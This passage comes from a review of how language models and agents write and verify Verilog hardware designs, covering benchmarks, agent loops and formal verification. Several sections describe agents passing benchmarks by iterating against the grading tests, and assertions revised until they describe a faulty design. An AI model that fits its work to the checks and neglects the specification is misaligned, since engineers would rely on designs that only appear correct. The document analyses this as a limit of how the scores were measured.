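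| CVDP, 302 RTL problems | Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 2026 | 50.7% |
| CVDP, 302 RTL problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | 2026 | 58.6% |

The scores on VerilogEval's first version come from Wang and colleagues. On the second version, Pinckney and colleagues report the GPT-4o score, Shi and colleagues tested the specialised models, and Iwata and colleagues tested the two general models of 2026. The scores on CVDP's 78 specification problems come from *ACE-RTL* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Shi and colleagues tested the first four models on the 302 problems. Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) tested the last two in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*. They seem to have used the same set, because their percentages match whole numbers of problems out of 302.

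The first specialised models were compared with a weak general model. The title of RTLCoder's 2023 paper said that the model outperformed GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 was already out. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that under RTLCoder's test procedure, GPT-4 scored 43.5% on the Human set and GPT-3.5 scored 26.7%. RTLCoder and CodeV both did very poorly on the later CVDP benchmark, where CodeV solved none of the problems that involved modifying or debugging existing code.

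ACE-RTL-Generator, the Verilog-writing part of NVIDIA's ACE-RTL agent, is the best case for specialisation. Deng and colleagues also tested it alone, and it averaged about 50% across the four kinds of CVDP problem they used, weighted by the number of problems, compared with 44% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 42% for GPT-5. Most of that lead came from the 55 problems about modifying code, where it scored 65.1%, compared with 43.6% for GPT-5 and 42.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the other three kinds it was less than two points ahead of the best general model, too small a lead to be meaningful with so few problems.

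General models overtook ACE-RTL-Generator almost immediately. Deng and colleagues' four categories contain 262 of the 302 problems, and ACE-RTL-Generator solved the equivalent of about 131 of them. Even if it had also solved the other 40 problems, it would have scored 56.8% overall, below the 58.6% that Yubeaton and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro in March 2026. Gemini received no special training for the comparison.

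The gap is wider on VerilogEval. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed 90% with their reasoning effort set to low, while the best specialised model in the table reached 69.2%.

### How specialised models are made

Public Verilog is scarce, so developers of specialised models use other language models to write most of the training data. RTLCoder used GPT to generate pairs of instructions and matching circuits from a pool of keywords and code samples.

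Deng and colleagues did this on a much larger scale. They collected about five million RTL files from public sources and kept 157,000 after removing duplicates, machine-generated files, very short or very long modules, code with syntax errors, and anything too similar to the test problems.

Two general models, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote new specifications and circuits based on these files. Language models made editing examples by removing a feature, such as overflow handling, from a working circuit and writing a request to restore it. They made debugging examples by inserting a realistic fault and describing its symptoms. Another language model graded each example from 1 to 5, and the team dropped those below 3. The team then trained a general coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the remaining 1.7 million examples. The editing examples closely resemble CVDP's modification problems,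 and Deng and colleagues credit them for the high score on those problems.

Other teams add reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems and a program rewards the answers that work. For CodeV-R1, the reward depended on automatically generated testbenches, which compare the model's circuit with a reference solution. Shi and colleagues use a common version of the method in which the model answers the same problem several times and training compares the answers with each other. Each answer gets an advantage:

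advantage = (its reward − the average reward) / the standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four answers passes and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers with positive advantages and less likely to produce the rest. If every answer passes or every answer fails, the model learns nothing from that problem, so Shi and colleagues left out problems that their model already solved five times out of five.

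These specialised models therefore rely on general models at nearly every step. Developers start from a general model, use others to write the training examples, and often use another to grade them. As general models improve, they can produce better training data for specialised models, but they also become harder to beat.

### What fine-tuning takes away

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that specialised models are often weak at reading long inputs, planning over several steps and following instructions. Their agent therefore uses their own model to write the Verilog and Claude Sonnet 4 to read the long error reports and work out what went wrong.

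Training data is part of the cause. The early models were trained mostly on short specifications followed by short modules, whereas a CVDP problem can run to several thousand tokens and may include existing code that the model has to leave mostly unchanged. A model trained only to write modules from scratch has had no training in editing existing code.

Fine-tuning can also erase a skill. Shi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of design-tool use and examples of reasoning alone. The model used tools on 97.4% of problems when the tool examples came last, but on none when they came first. Offering tools to CodeV-R1, which had never learned to use them, cut its CVDP score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

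Fine-tuned models can also depend too much on the wording of a problem. Wang and colleagues rewrote test descriptions in different styles without changing their meaning. CodeV's score fell by 9.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly and the score of Llama, an open general model, went up. CodeV had apparently learned something about the test's writing style.

### Problems with the tests

A model can fail a problem because the problem itself is flawed. Wang and colleagues examined the problems that every model failed and found that 4% to 10% of each test was flawed. Some VerilogEval problems require a register to start at zero without saying so. Others contain a diagram whose labels don't match the reference solution. These flaws limit how high a model can score, and the best general models are now near that limit. *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent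 Workflow* (2026) found seven faulty problems in the first version of VerilogEval. Given five attempts at each problem, GPT-5 solved 146 of the other 149.

A weak testbench, by contrast, passes wrong code. While building *CPU-Eval*, Iwata and colleagues found that a circuit could pass a processor's own test programs even though it wrote zero to memory whatever value it was supposed to store, because the comparison recorded the processor's registers but not its memory. They fixed this gap, but other tests probably have similar ones, which would inflate the scores of general and specialised models alike.

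The size of the problems matters more. *CPU-Eval* has models write 339 parts of six real open-source processors, with a median length of 106 lines. Each part is put into the complete processor, which then runs test programs. In one case, the general model Gemma 4 31B wrote code for the Ibex processor's arithmetic unit that dropped the top bit of two numbers, so a division gave −6 instead of −7.

Claude Opus 5 scored 92.7% on VerilogEval but 62.9% on this test, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.2% and 47.5%. Five general models with published parameters scored between 19% and 25% on this test. On SystemVerilog parts longer than 500 lines, Claude scored 43.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 20.2%, and the other five averaged 1.4%. High VerilogEval scores are therefore a poor predictor of how well a model writes code for a real processor. Iwata and colleagues tested no specialised models, but those that did well on VerilogEval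 and badly on CVDP would probably score poorly here too.

The effect of leaked test problems is harder to judge. *VeriContaminated* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs that models had seen problems from VerilogEval and RTLLM during training. One method collects 50 answers to a problem and checks whether they are suspiciously alike. The other checks whether the model can easily predict even the least predictable parts of a text. Both methods flagged nearly every problem for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The study also found close matches to the reference solutions in the training data of two specialised models, RTLCoder and VeriGen.

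The evidence about the specialised models is more direct, because anyone can inspect their training data. A general model might give 50 similar answers because a short problem has one obvious solution. GPT-4o also passed only 60% of VerilogEval in the same study, so it probably hadn't memorised all the answers. The two methods also gave very different results for some models. For LLaMA 2 on RTLLM, one flagged 24% of the problems and the other 84%.

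Leakage is less of a concern for the first CVDP scores because engineers wrote the problems from scratch. But the problems have been public since June 2025, and newer models, both general and specialised, may have been trained on them. *CPU-Eval* has the same weakness because it uses processors whose code is public. Claude Opus 5 did better on parts of BOOM, a popular open-source processor, than on parts of similar length from a little-known one, and Iwata and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on more of BOOM's code.

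### The case for small models

It is hardly fair to compare a 7-billion-parameter model with the largest general models, and at similar sizes specialisation often helps. On VerilogEval v2, SiliconMind-V1 scored 69.2% with 8 billion parameters, while Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, scored 53.7%. ACE-RTL-Generator, with 32 billion parameters, averaged 50% on the four kinds of CVDP problem, while Qwen3-Coder, a general coding model with 480 billion, averaged about 34%. Training ACE-RTL-Generator took around 10,000 GPU hours, which Deng and colleagues describe as modest compared with what a leading general model needs. They also omitted written-out reasoning from its training data so that it would answer quickly.

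Specialised models do not always score higher than general ones. Shi and colleagues found that InCoder, a 32-billion-parameter model for industrial code, scored 61.5% on VerilogEval v2, below the 70.3% of the general Qwen3-32B. ChipSeek-R1, with 7 billion parameters, scored 74.0% on RTLLM, close to the 75.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2, a general model nearly a hundred times larger. On CVDP, however, ChipSeek-R1 scored 20.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 36.8%. A small specialised model may therefore suit short, routine modules better than changes to a complicated design.

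Privacy is the other argument, as it was for ChipNeMo. Xu and colleagues say the industry is moving towards running models on companies' own machines and improving the security of cloud services. A small model is cheap to run in-house.

But companies can also download general models and run them privately, and some of these are small. Gemma 4 31B scored 69.2% on VerilogEval v2 without any Verilog fine-tuning, the same as SiliconMind-V1, though Gemma is about four times larger. Kimi K2.5, a much larger downloadable model, scored 47.4% on the 302 CVDP problems, well above the small specialised models. A company with enough computers could run it without sending anything outside its own network.

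Specialised training probably helps most where public examples are rarest. Iwata and colleagues compared processors written in SystemVerilog with others written in Chisel and SpinalHDL, two less common hardware languages. On parts of 51 to 100 lines, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 80% in SystemVerilog, 45% in Chisel and 7% in SpinalHDL. Stack Overflow, the programming question-and-answer site, had 3,672 questions about SystemVerilog, 695 about Chisel and 13 about SpinalHDL. A company that writes its designs in a rare or private language could benefit from training its own model, much as extra training helped ChipNeMo with Tcl.

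## What does an agent add, and does a specialised model still help?

Letting a model test and revise its code raises its score far more than training it on Verilog does. In an NVIDIA experiment that measured both, testing and revising solved 99 more of the 262 problems, and using a specialised model in the same process solved another 11. Agents built on general models alone have since passed nearly every public test. Those scores overstate the agents' ability, though, because most of them could check their work against the same tests used to grade them.

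### One trip round the loop

In the basic agent loop that Yubeaton and colleagues describe, a program sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with commands, and the program runs them and sends back the output. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

Suppose the task is the adder that stops at 255. The agent reads the specification and plans to add the inputs, compare the total with 255 and output the smaller of the two. It then writes the line that fooled the engineer earlier:

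```verilog
assign y = (a + b > 8'd255) ? 8'd255 : a + b;
```

The compiler accepts this. (If the model had left out a semicolon, the compiler would have given the line number, and the agent would have fixed that first.) Next the agent writes a testbench that tries all 65,536 pairs and works out the expected answers in 32-bit numbers. The simulator prints:

```
1 + 255: got 0, expected 255
32640 of 65536 pairs wrong
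```

Exactly 32,640 pairs have a sum above 255, so the circuit never saturates. The failing example suggests why, since its sum of 256 needs nine bits and the lower eight are all zero. The model concludes that the comparison lost the carry, so it adds a nine-wire `sum` to keep it. The next simulation finds no wrong pairs, and the agent stops.

This repair depended on a good testbench. If the agent had computed the expected answers with the same 8-bit expression as the circuit, they would have contained the same error and every pair would have passed. So an agent's score depends heavily on where its tests come from.

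### VerilogCoder and MAGE

In 2024, researchers got large gains by dividing this loop among several agents, all running the same general model with different instructions.

*VerilogCoder* (Ho, Ren and Khailany, 2024) used a planner, a coding agent and a debugging agent. The planner split the task into steps and listed the signals and state changes each one involved. The debugging agent had a custom tool for reading waveforms, which record each signal's value over time. Starting from a wrong output, the tool worked back through the signals that fed it and printed their values beside the code. GPT-4 Turbo scored 60.3% alone on VerilogEval v2 and 94.2% inside VerilogCoder, which used about 13 times as many tokens. With a simpler planner and no waveform tool, the agents scored 66.7%. Adding the tool alone raised the score to 78.2%, and adding the better planner alone raised it to 74.4%.

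In *MAGE*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used separate agents to write the testbench, write the RTL, judge the results and debug. They worried that a model writing both code and tests in one conversation would bias the tests towards its own code. MAGE wrote many versions of a circuit, scored each by the share of checks it passed, and debugged the best ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.4% alone, 83.9% when all the agents shared one conversation, and 93.6% when each agent had its own. Making the sampling more random raised the best score to 95.7%.

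Both systems had help from VerilogEval's own testbench. VerilogCoder debugged its circuits against it, and MAGE used it when it was available. MAGE was also less successful on ChipBench, a newer and harder set of problems. According to *ChipCraftBrain* (2026), it solved only 37.4% of them, while the best single model solved 30.7%.

### The March 2026 study of agents on CVDP

Yubeaton and colleagues gave their agents a harder job. In part of CVDP, each problem is a small project folder. The agent gets a short request and must find the specification and existing code itself, then edit the files rather than reply with code. It can compile and simulate its design, but it submits without knowing whether its design will pass the hidden tests.

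The team compared four set-ups. In the first, the model had no tools, received every file in one prompt and answered once. The simple agent had file commands, a compiler and a simulator. The structured agent had to follow five steps: read every file, write a plan, make only the planned changes, check the result, and finish only after the code compiled. The fourth set-up added Verilator, which flags suspicious code, and Yosys, an open-source synthesis program.

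| Model | No tools | Simple agent | Structured agent | Structured agent, more tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.4% | 42.4% | 47.6% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.0% | 45.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.7% | 43.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.5 | 34.1% | 21.7% | 25.0% | 23.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 27.2% | 28.3% | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| MiniMax | 23.9% | 23.6% | not tested | not tested |
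| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.4% | 16.3% | 20.7% | 22.8% |

Yubeaton and colleagues conclude that a simple agent often lowers a frontier model's score, while a structured agent matches or exceeds the model alone. Their table supports a weaker claim, because the simple agent lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by five points and Kimi K2.5's by twelve but raised Claude Opus 4.6's by almost seven and GPT-5.3 Codex's by almost four. Part of the reported loss comes from comparing these scores with the models' higher scores on a different set of problems, CVDP's 302 single-prompt problems.

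The structured agent restored what Gemini 3.1 Pro had lost but added little more. The percentages are consistent with 92 problems run five times each. If so, 47.4% and 47.6% differ by a single run. Kimi K2.5 still scored well below its result without tools, and only Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly beat its own, by about five problems. The structured agent might have helped Claude or GPT more, but the team did not test it with them.

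The structured instructions cut the crash rate from 9.1% to 1.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 39.1% to 25.0% for Kimi K2.5 and from 27.2% to 12.0% for GLM-4.7. In one crash, Gemini had written a pseudorandom number generator and fixed a compiler error, but then its simulation printed so much output that the conversation exceeded the model's limit of about a million tokens. Fewer crashes did not always mean more correct designs, since GLM-4.7 solved one fewer problem with the instructions. Depending on the model and set-up, between 50% and 96% of failures were runs in which the agent finished normally but submitted a wrong circuit.

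With the simple agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more often correct when it simulated its design. It ran a simulation in 27% of its correct runs and 8% of its incorrect ones. This may partly be because some problems are easier both to simulate and to solve. GLM-4.7 simulated in 97% of its runs and compiled about six times per run, yet it solved far fewer problems than Gemini. It seems to have run the tools repeatedly without making much use of the results.

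This is half of the team's explanation for the gap between open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones. The other half is crashes. On easy problems, the two open and two closed models that the team studied closely all passed 62% to 71%. On hard problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 51% and crashed in 10% of runs, while Kimi K2.5 passed 36% and crashed in 40%, and GLM-4.7 passed 28% and crashed in 48%. (These pass rates seem to use a more generous count than the table, because they put GLM-4.7 at 43.5% overall rather than 28.3%.)

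The explanation fits these models, but it has little to do with whether they are open. Gemini 2.5 Flash is closed but passed only 8% of the hard problems, fewer than either open model. The gap seems to be more between strong and weak models, and newer open models have since done very well as agents.

### ACE-RTL: how much comes from the loop?

NVIDIA's ACE-RTL combines a specialised model with a general one. The specialised model, a 32-billion-parameter generator that scored well on CVDP by itself, writes the Verilog. When a simulation fails, scripts condense the output into a list of expected and actual values. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the reflector, then identifies the likely cause and suggests a repair. A coordinator, which uses scripts and some help from Claude, records which fixes worked and triggers a fresh start when the same error keeps returning.

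One of the hardest problems was to design a circuit that detects clock jitter by measuring the time between ticks. Every attempt started checking for jitter before it had measured one full interval. The coordinator identified this shared failure and restarted the design with a note about the cause. After two restarts, the generator added a flag that made the circuit wait for that measurement.

Deng and colleagues ran the loop with their specialised generator and again with Claude Sonnet 4 in its place. The table gives their percentages as numbers of problems. A model working alone gets credit for a problem if any of its five attempts passes.

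| Set-up | Code completion | Specification to RTL | Modification | Debugging | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 37 | 40 | 27 | 19 | 123 |
| Specialised generator alone | 38 | 41 | 37 | 20 | 136 |
| Loop, Claude as generator | 76 | 70 | 45 | 31 | 222 |
| Loop, specialised generator | 76 | 75 | 50 | 32 | 233 |
| Problems in the set | 94 | 78 | 55 | 35 | 262 |

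With the loop, Claude solved 99 more problems and the specialised model solved 97 more. The specialised model solved 13 more problems than Claude without the loop and 11 more with it. Five of those 11 were modification problems, which NVIDIA's training examples closely resemble, and none were code completion problems. Deng and colleagues are right that the specialised model beat Claude in the loop, but specialisation added about a ninth as many solved problems as the loop did.

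The specialised model did handle some hardware idioms better than Claude. A serial transmitter needed timing pulses at a rate that does not divide evenly into the clock rate. The usual method is to add a fixed number to a running total on every clock tick and send a pulse whenever the total overflows. The specialised model wrote this correctly, but Claude updated the total and the pulse in one combined assignment, which made the timing unreliable.

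The loop also had far more attempts. ACE-RTL runs five copies at once, each with up to 30 rounds, and stops when one copy passes, so a problem can get 150 attempts. More attempts alone would probably have helped little, however. On the specification problems, Claude solved 49.5% per attempt on average and 51.3% given five attempts, so it mostly failed the same problems each time. Feedback from the simulator must account for most of the gain. (Running five copies mainly saves time. On code completion, it cut the average from 11.3 rounds to 4.0, but five copies running four rounds each do about 20 rounds of work.)

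The experiment can't show how much the general model contributed as reflector, because Claude was the reflector in both versions of the loop. The nearest comparison is ScaleRTL, an older specialised model that NVIDIA also ran with extra reasoning but no general model. The extra reasoning raised its total only from 82 problems to 88. But ScaleRTL was a weaker model to begin with, so this is only a hint that a specialised model needs help with diagnosis.

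The feedback came from the benchmark's own tests, so ACE-RTL's 89% is hard to compare with the scores of 20% to 50% in the March study. On one problem, a decoder for a communication link, ACE-RTL failed the final test many times before its reflector inferred from the failures that the circuit needed an alignment step missing from the specification. Deng and colleagues present this as skill at finding gaps in a specification, and it is, but an engineer starting a new design has no finished set of correct tests to reveal those gaps.

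### Dropping the specialised generator

In 2026 NVIDIA ran the same loop with a single general model in every role. Across nine CVDP categories, including testbench writing, it reports average pass rates of 97.1% for Nemotron 3 Ultra, 95.2% for Kimi K2.6 and 92.1% for GLM 5.2. All three are open general models, so a high score no longer required a separate specialised generator.

NVIDIA also published scores for the three models with and without the loop:

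| Model | Alone | In the ACE-RTL loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 5.2 | 44.0% | 94.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 68.6% | 97.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 65.7% | 100.0% |

These percentages fit the 35 debugging problems. If they come from that set, the three models solved 33, 34 and 35 problems, while the original pairing of a specialised generator and Claude solved 32. These small differences don't suggest that removing the specialised model did any harm. The loop also nearly erased the differences between the general models. GLM 5.2 started about 25 points behind Kimi K2.6 and finished three points behind.

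However, Nemotron 3 Ultra had been trained on much of the same specialised material. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes fine-tuning the model on about 1.2 million ACE-RTL examples, as well as examples from mathematics, science, chat, web search and office work. NVIDIA had moved its Verilog examples into a general model instead of keeping a separate model for them.

It is unclear how much those examples helped, because NVIDIA did not publish scores for a version trained without them. Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Nemotron when each model worked alone and two points lower in the loop, so any advantage in accuracy was probably small. Nemotron used about 6,600 tokens per round, compared with roughly 9,200 for GLM 5.2 and 22,600 for Kimi K2.6. Training on Verilog might have contributed, but so might many other differences between the models. NVIDIA was also promoting its own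 model and did not report how many rounds each one needed.

Two of the ACE-RTL researchers also worked on HORIZON, an agent described in *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026). HORIZON uses GPT-5.3 as a single agent, with no specialised generator. It keeps each design in Git, a standard program for recording changes to code. After each round it runs the tests, saves the design if it passes, and otherwise logs the failure for the next attempt.

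HORIZON passed every problem in RTLLM, VerilogEval v2 and the same nine CVDP categories. It failed only one problem on ChipBench, where MAGE had scored 37.4%, and that problem's specification contradicted its tests. HORIZON passed 47.8% of all the problems in the first round. The rest needed more rounds, and the code-completion set took 82.

HORIZON accepted a design if it passed the benchmark's own tests. A perfect score shows that GPT-5.3 can keep repairing a design until it satisfies a given set of tests, which is useful when good tests exist. It is weaker evidence that the designs are correct. Wang and colleagues found that some VerilogEval problems leave out a requirement that their tests enforce. An agent can pass those only by a lucky guess or by learning from the test results. Yu and colleagues do not claim to have solved hardware design, and they see verification quality as one of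 the main remaining bottlenecks.

### An agent that never saw the tests

*Kolpona* (Farazi, Uddin and colleagues, November 2026) provides evidence from agents without this advantage. Ten agents designed each circuit independently. They could compile their code but never saw the benchmark's testbench or reference solution. A program then simulated all ten designs on the same inputs, grouped those that behaved alike, and provisionally chose the largest group.

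If seven of ten adders stop at 255 and three wrap round, the simulation separates them as soon as a sum passes 255, and Kolpona favours the seven because they are the majority. Sometimes most of the agents make the same mistake, so Kolpona also runs much longer simulations, asks the model to judge between designs that disagree, and tries any examples given in the specification. A specification that included "200 + 100 gives 255" would rule out the adders that wrap round even if they were the majority.

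Qwen3.8-27B, a general model with 27 billion parameters, scored 73.1% alone on VerilogEval v2 and 94.9% with this procedure. On RTLLM, its score rose from 66.0% to 92.0%. The RTLLM result is more trustworthy because the team looked at VerilogEval outputs while developing the last stage of selection, but ran RTLLM only once, after finishing the system. An agent can therefore add more than 20 percentage points to a model's score without seeing the grading tests, at least on small circuits.

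Kolpona also directly tests specialised weights. Farazi and colleagues looked for recurring mistakes in the models' Verilog, such as declaring the same connection twice or putting decimal digits in a binary number. Claude then proposed changes to individual neurons to suppress these mistakes, and the team kept a change only if it helped on practice problems.

Changing 16 neurons in Qwen3.5-4B raised its VerilogEval score from 31.7% to 55.4%, and the agent procedure then raised it to 77.6%. The larger, 27-billion-parameter model had far fewer unwanted behaviours. The team made only one small change to it, to encourage tool use, and this had no clear effect on its accuracy. Nearly all of its gain came from the agent procedure.

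Even in the small model, the changes added little knowledge of hardware. Some stopped it from reasoning endlessly without answering, and together they raised its score on a test of short Python programs from 67.7% to 77.5%. A larger general model needed such fixes less.

### Weights, tools and procedures

Specialised weights now seem to matter mainly for small models. They more than made up for smaller size in NVIDIA's single-attempt tests, and they helped Kolpona's 4-billion-parameter model a great deal. A company that wants a cheap private model may still find them worthwhile, though Kolpona ran its 27-billion-parameter general model on one graphics card with 32 GB of memory. For larger models inside a loop, the best evidence for specialised weights is ACE-RTL's 11 extra problems, but the comparison was with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

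The compiler and simulator have proved the hardest specialised tools to do without. Every successful agent here relies on them, because a model has no other reliable way to find out how its circuit behaves. Tools that make up for a model's weaknesses have not stayed as useful. VerilogCoder's planner and waveform tool together added 27 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score in 2024, but HORIZON got its perfect scores without either. In the March study, adding Verilator and Yosys made almost no difference to most models.

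Procedures still matter, but they need not be specific to hardware. Reading all the files before editing, keeping a record of failed fixes and comparing independent attempts are also good practice in ordinary programming. The Kolpona team moved its harness to Python and found that it helped there too. Most of the hardware knowledge in these agents is now in the general model, the EDA engines and the tests.

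Nobody seems to have published the experiment that would settle what specialised weights still add. It would run a specialised generator and a leading general model from late 2026 in the same agent loop, with the same number of attempts and the grading tests hidden from both.

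## Can general models check that a design is correct?

General models can write working testbenches and find most of the faults in a design, but they seldom finish a whole verification job. On a benchmark from November 2026, the best agent caught 86% of the planted faults but met every requirement on only 20 of 95 designs. Misread specifications are a harder problem, because a model that misunderstands what a circuit should do can write both the wrong circuit and a test that accepts it.

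### What verification costs

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people who work on chip projects, found that verification takes about half of project time and that most projects run late. Only 5% of those designing chips for manufacture reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Siemens sells verification software, and the survey can't show why the figure fell. Logic errors are still a major cause of re-spins, but respondents also named firmware, power, timing and security.

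A re-spin is expensive partly because the fault is in the masks, so the company has to pay for new ones. Before that, engineers have to find the fault in a chip whose internal wires they mostly can't probe.

Companies therefore assign many engineers to verification. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) cites industry figures from 2024 in which chip projects averaged more than 14 verification engineers and about 12 designers at their peak. The designers spent about half their time on verification too.

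### Coverage, assertions and proof

The faulty adder from earlier, which wraps round, is wrong on 32,640 of the 65,536 pairs of inputs. But a test of all 16,384 pairs with both inputs below 128, a quarter of the total, finds no error because the largest sum is 127 + 127 = 254.

Engineers use coverage to notice such gaps. Coverage measures how much of a design the tests have exercised, and simulators report several kinds:

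- Line coverage counts the lines of code that ran. The adder's only working line runs on every pair, so this reaches 100% at once.
- Branch coverage counts the outcomes of each choice. The tests never selected the value 255, so one of the two outcomes is missing.
- Condition coverage looks at the parts of each logical condition and whether each has been both true and false.
- Toggle coverage counts the wires that have switched between 0 and 1. The top wires of `a` and `b` stayed at 0 throughout.

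An engineer who saw the missing branch would try larger numbers, and 200 + 100 would expose the fault. But coverage only shows that the tests reached a piece of logic. If a typing error capped the adder's output at 254 instead of 255, a testbench could apply 200 + 100, reach full coverage and still miss the error because it never checked the output.

Engineers can also write the properties described earlier into the code as assertions, and the simulator reports any violation. This one states that the output is never smaller than either input:

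```verilog
assert (y >= a && y >= b);
```

An assertion that an 8-bit adder's output is never smaller than either input fails on all 32,640 input pairs whose sum wraps round, because a wrapped sum is always smaller than both inputs. But a useless circuit that outputs 255 for everything would also satisfy it, so an assertion can be true of a design and still be weak evidence that the design is correct.

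Simulation checks an assertion only on the inputs that someone tries, and nobody can try all 2<sup>128</sup> pairs for a 64-bit adder. Formal verification software instead turns the circuit and the assertion into one logical formula. A program called a solver then searches for an input that breaks the assertion, and uses logic to rule out huge groups of inputs at once. It either finds a counterexample, such as 1 + 255, or proves that none exists.

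Equivalence checking applies the same idea to two designs. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the free program Yosys does it. Yosys feeds the same inputs to both circuits, compares each pair of output wires, and combines the comparisons into a single signal that drops to 0 if any pair differs. A solver then looks for an input that makes the signal drop.

Circuits with registers need an extra step because their outputs depend on what happened earlier. The software first shows that the two designs agree after a reset, then that if they have agreed so far, they will also agree on the next clock tick. Ghorab and colleagues limit this reasoning to 30 ticks and accept that it could miss a fault that appears only later. The number of possible internal states grows very quickly as designs get larger. Formal tools often can't finish, as Zheng and colleagues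 note, and most verification is still done by simulation.

### Writing a whole testbench

Most industrial testbenches follow the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a standard way of dividing a testbench into reusable parts. Some parts generate inputs and others record what the design does. A separate program, the reference model, predicts the correct outputs for comparison. A testbench for a moderately complex circuit that connects two kinds of on-chip bus takes 3,000 to 8,000 lines of code and 40 to 100 hours of an engineer's time, according to *An Agentic Python Framework for LLM-Driven UVM Testbench Synthesis* (2026).

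*DVBench* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested general agents on this job. It used 95 open-source designs of 142 to 22,722 lines, each with a specification and a reference testbench written by human experts. The agent received the specification and the list of connections but not the design's code. It had to list the design's features, plan the tests and build the testbench. It could simulate the testbench against a hidden correct design as often as it liked within 300 turns.

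Qian and colleagues then ran each testbench on the correct design and on ten copies with one fault each. One faulty queue, for example, drops a value that repeats the previous one, so only a test that sends the same value twice in a row can detect the fault. To succeed, an agent had to meet every requirement below. The results are for the best combination, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex.

| Requirement | Designs out of 95 |
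| --- | --- |
| Testbench compiles | 95 |
| Accepts the correct design | 90 |
| Reference model makes no wrong prediction | 67 |
| Catches all ten faults | 53 |
| At least 90% on all four kinds of coverage | 35 |
| Everything together | 20 |

Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, succeeded on 16 designs. GPT-6 Astra took about 16 minutes per design, so even an incomplete testbench might save an engineer days of work.

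The low total is partly due to the benchmark's rules. The agents could not read the code and got no coverage reports, though a verification engineer normally has both, and coverage was the requirement they failed most often. In another respect the benchmark was easier than real verification, because the agents had a correct design to test against, which an engineer with a new chip does not have.

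Coverage was also a poor guide to fault-finding. GPT-6 Astra reached the coverage targets on 35 designs but still missed at least one fault in 10 of them.

Qian and colleagues examined 50 failures from an earlier round. In 35 of them the tests were not thorough enough, usually because the inputs were varied but didn't distinguish the right behaviour from a plausible wrong one. For example, one design was a network filter that accepts packets of type 0x0800. The agent tried several forbidden types, but none that differed from 0x0800 only in the last bit, so a faulty filter that ignored that bit passed. Another 13 failures came from errors in the reference model. In the last two, the tests took too long to simulate, and one of them included a phase of more than 94 million clock cycles.

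### Proposing assertions

An engineer who writes assertions has to find each requirement in the specification, identify the signals it concerns and get the timing right to the clock tick. *From Language to Logic* (Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar, 2026) describes ProofLoop, an agent built to do this work. The agent searches the design for relevant signals, writes an assertion and submits it to JasperGold, a commercial formal tool from Cadence. If the proof fails, the agent revises the assertion, for up to three rounds. On FVEval, a public test, 93.7% of its assertions had correct syntax and 82.0% were functionally correct.

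*LLM-enabled Behavior Driven Development Workflow for Formally Verified Hardware Designs* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a model turns the specification first into structured scenarios and then into assertions. JasperGold could prove 2.3 times as large a share of these assertions as of those from AssertionForge, an earlier system based on language models.

A high proof rate is less reassuring than it sounds. *AssertLLM2* (2026) warns that a proved assertion may still be trivial, weak or vacuous, meaning that its condition never arises. The adder shows how easily this can happen:

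```verilog
if (a + b > 8'd255) assert (y == 8'd255);
```

The condition in this assertion is never true, because Verilog again cuts the sum to eight bits before the comparison. The assertion therefore never checks anything, and a formal tool would prove it for the faulty adder, even though it looks like an exact statement of the requirement.

A related risk arises when an agent uses feedback from the prover to keep revising an assertion until the design satisfies it. If the design is wrong, the final assertion may describe the fault. The method therefore works best on designs that engineers already trust and have the least need to check.

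Model-written assertions are safer when they are used to help a formal tool complete a proof. Formal tools often fail to prove a true property because they lack some intermediate fact about the design. In *CIll* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 reads the code of a processor core and proposes such facts as helper assertions. The formal tool also checks the helpers, so a wrong suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

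### Tracing a failure to its cause

A failed simulation shows that an output was wrong at some moment, but the cause may lie thousands of clock ticks earlier in another module. Engineers trace it through waveforms, which are recordings of the design's signals over time. *Back to the Future* (2026), a project done partly at Google, notes that these recordings can run to terabytes, far more than any model can read, so its agent sends queries to a program that searches them.

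*RTLDetective* (2026) addresses a different weakness, models' tendency to infer what a signal probably did without checking. A small model predicts the values of suspicious signals and tests its predictions by simulation. Once it has narrowed down the bug's location, a larger model writes the repair.

Deng and colleagues withheld waveforms from ACE-RTL because they worry that an agent given waveforms will fit its design to the tests and neglect the specification. They acknowledge that waveforms often raise an agent's pass rate.

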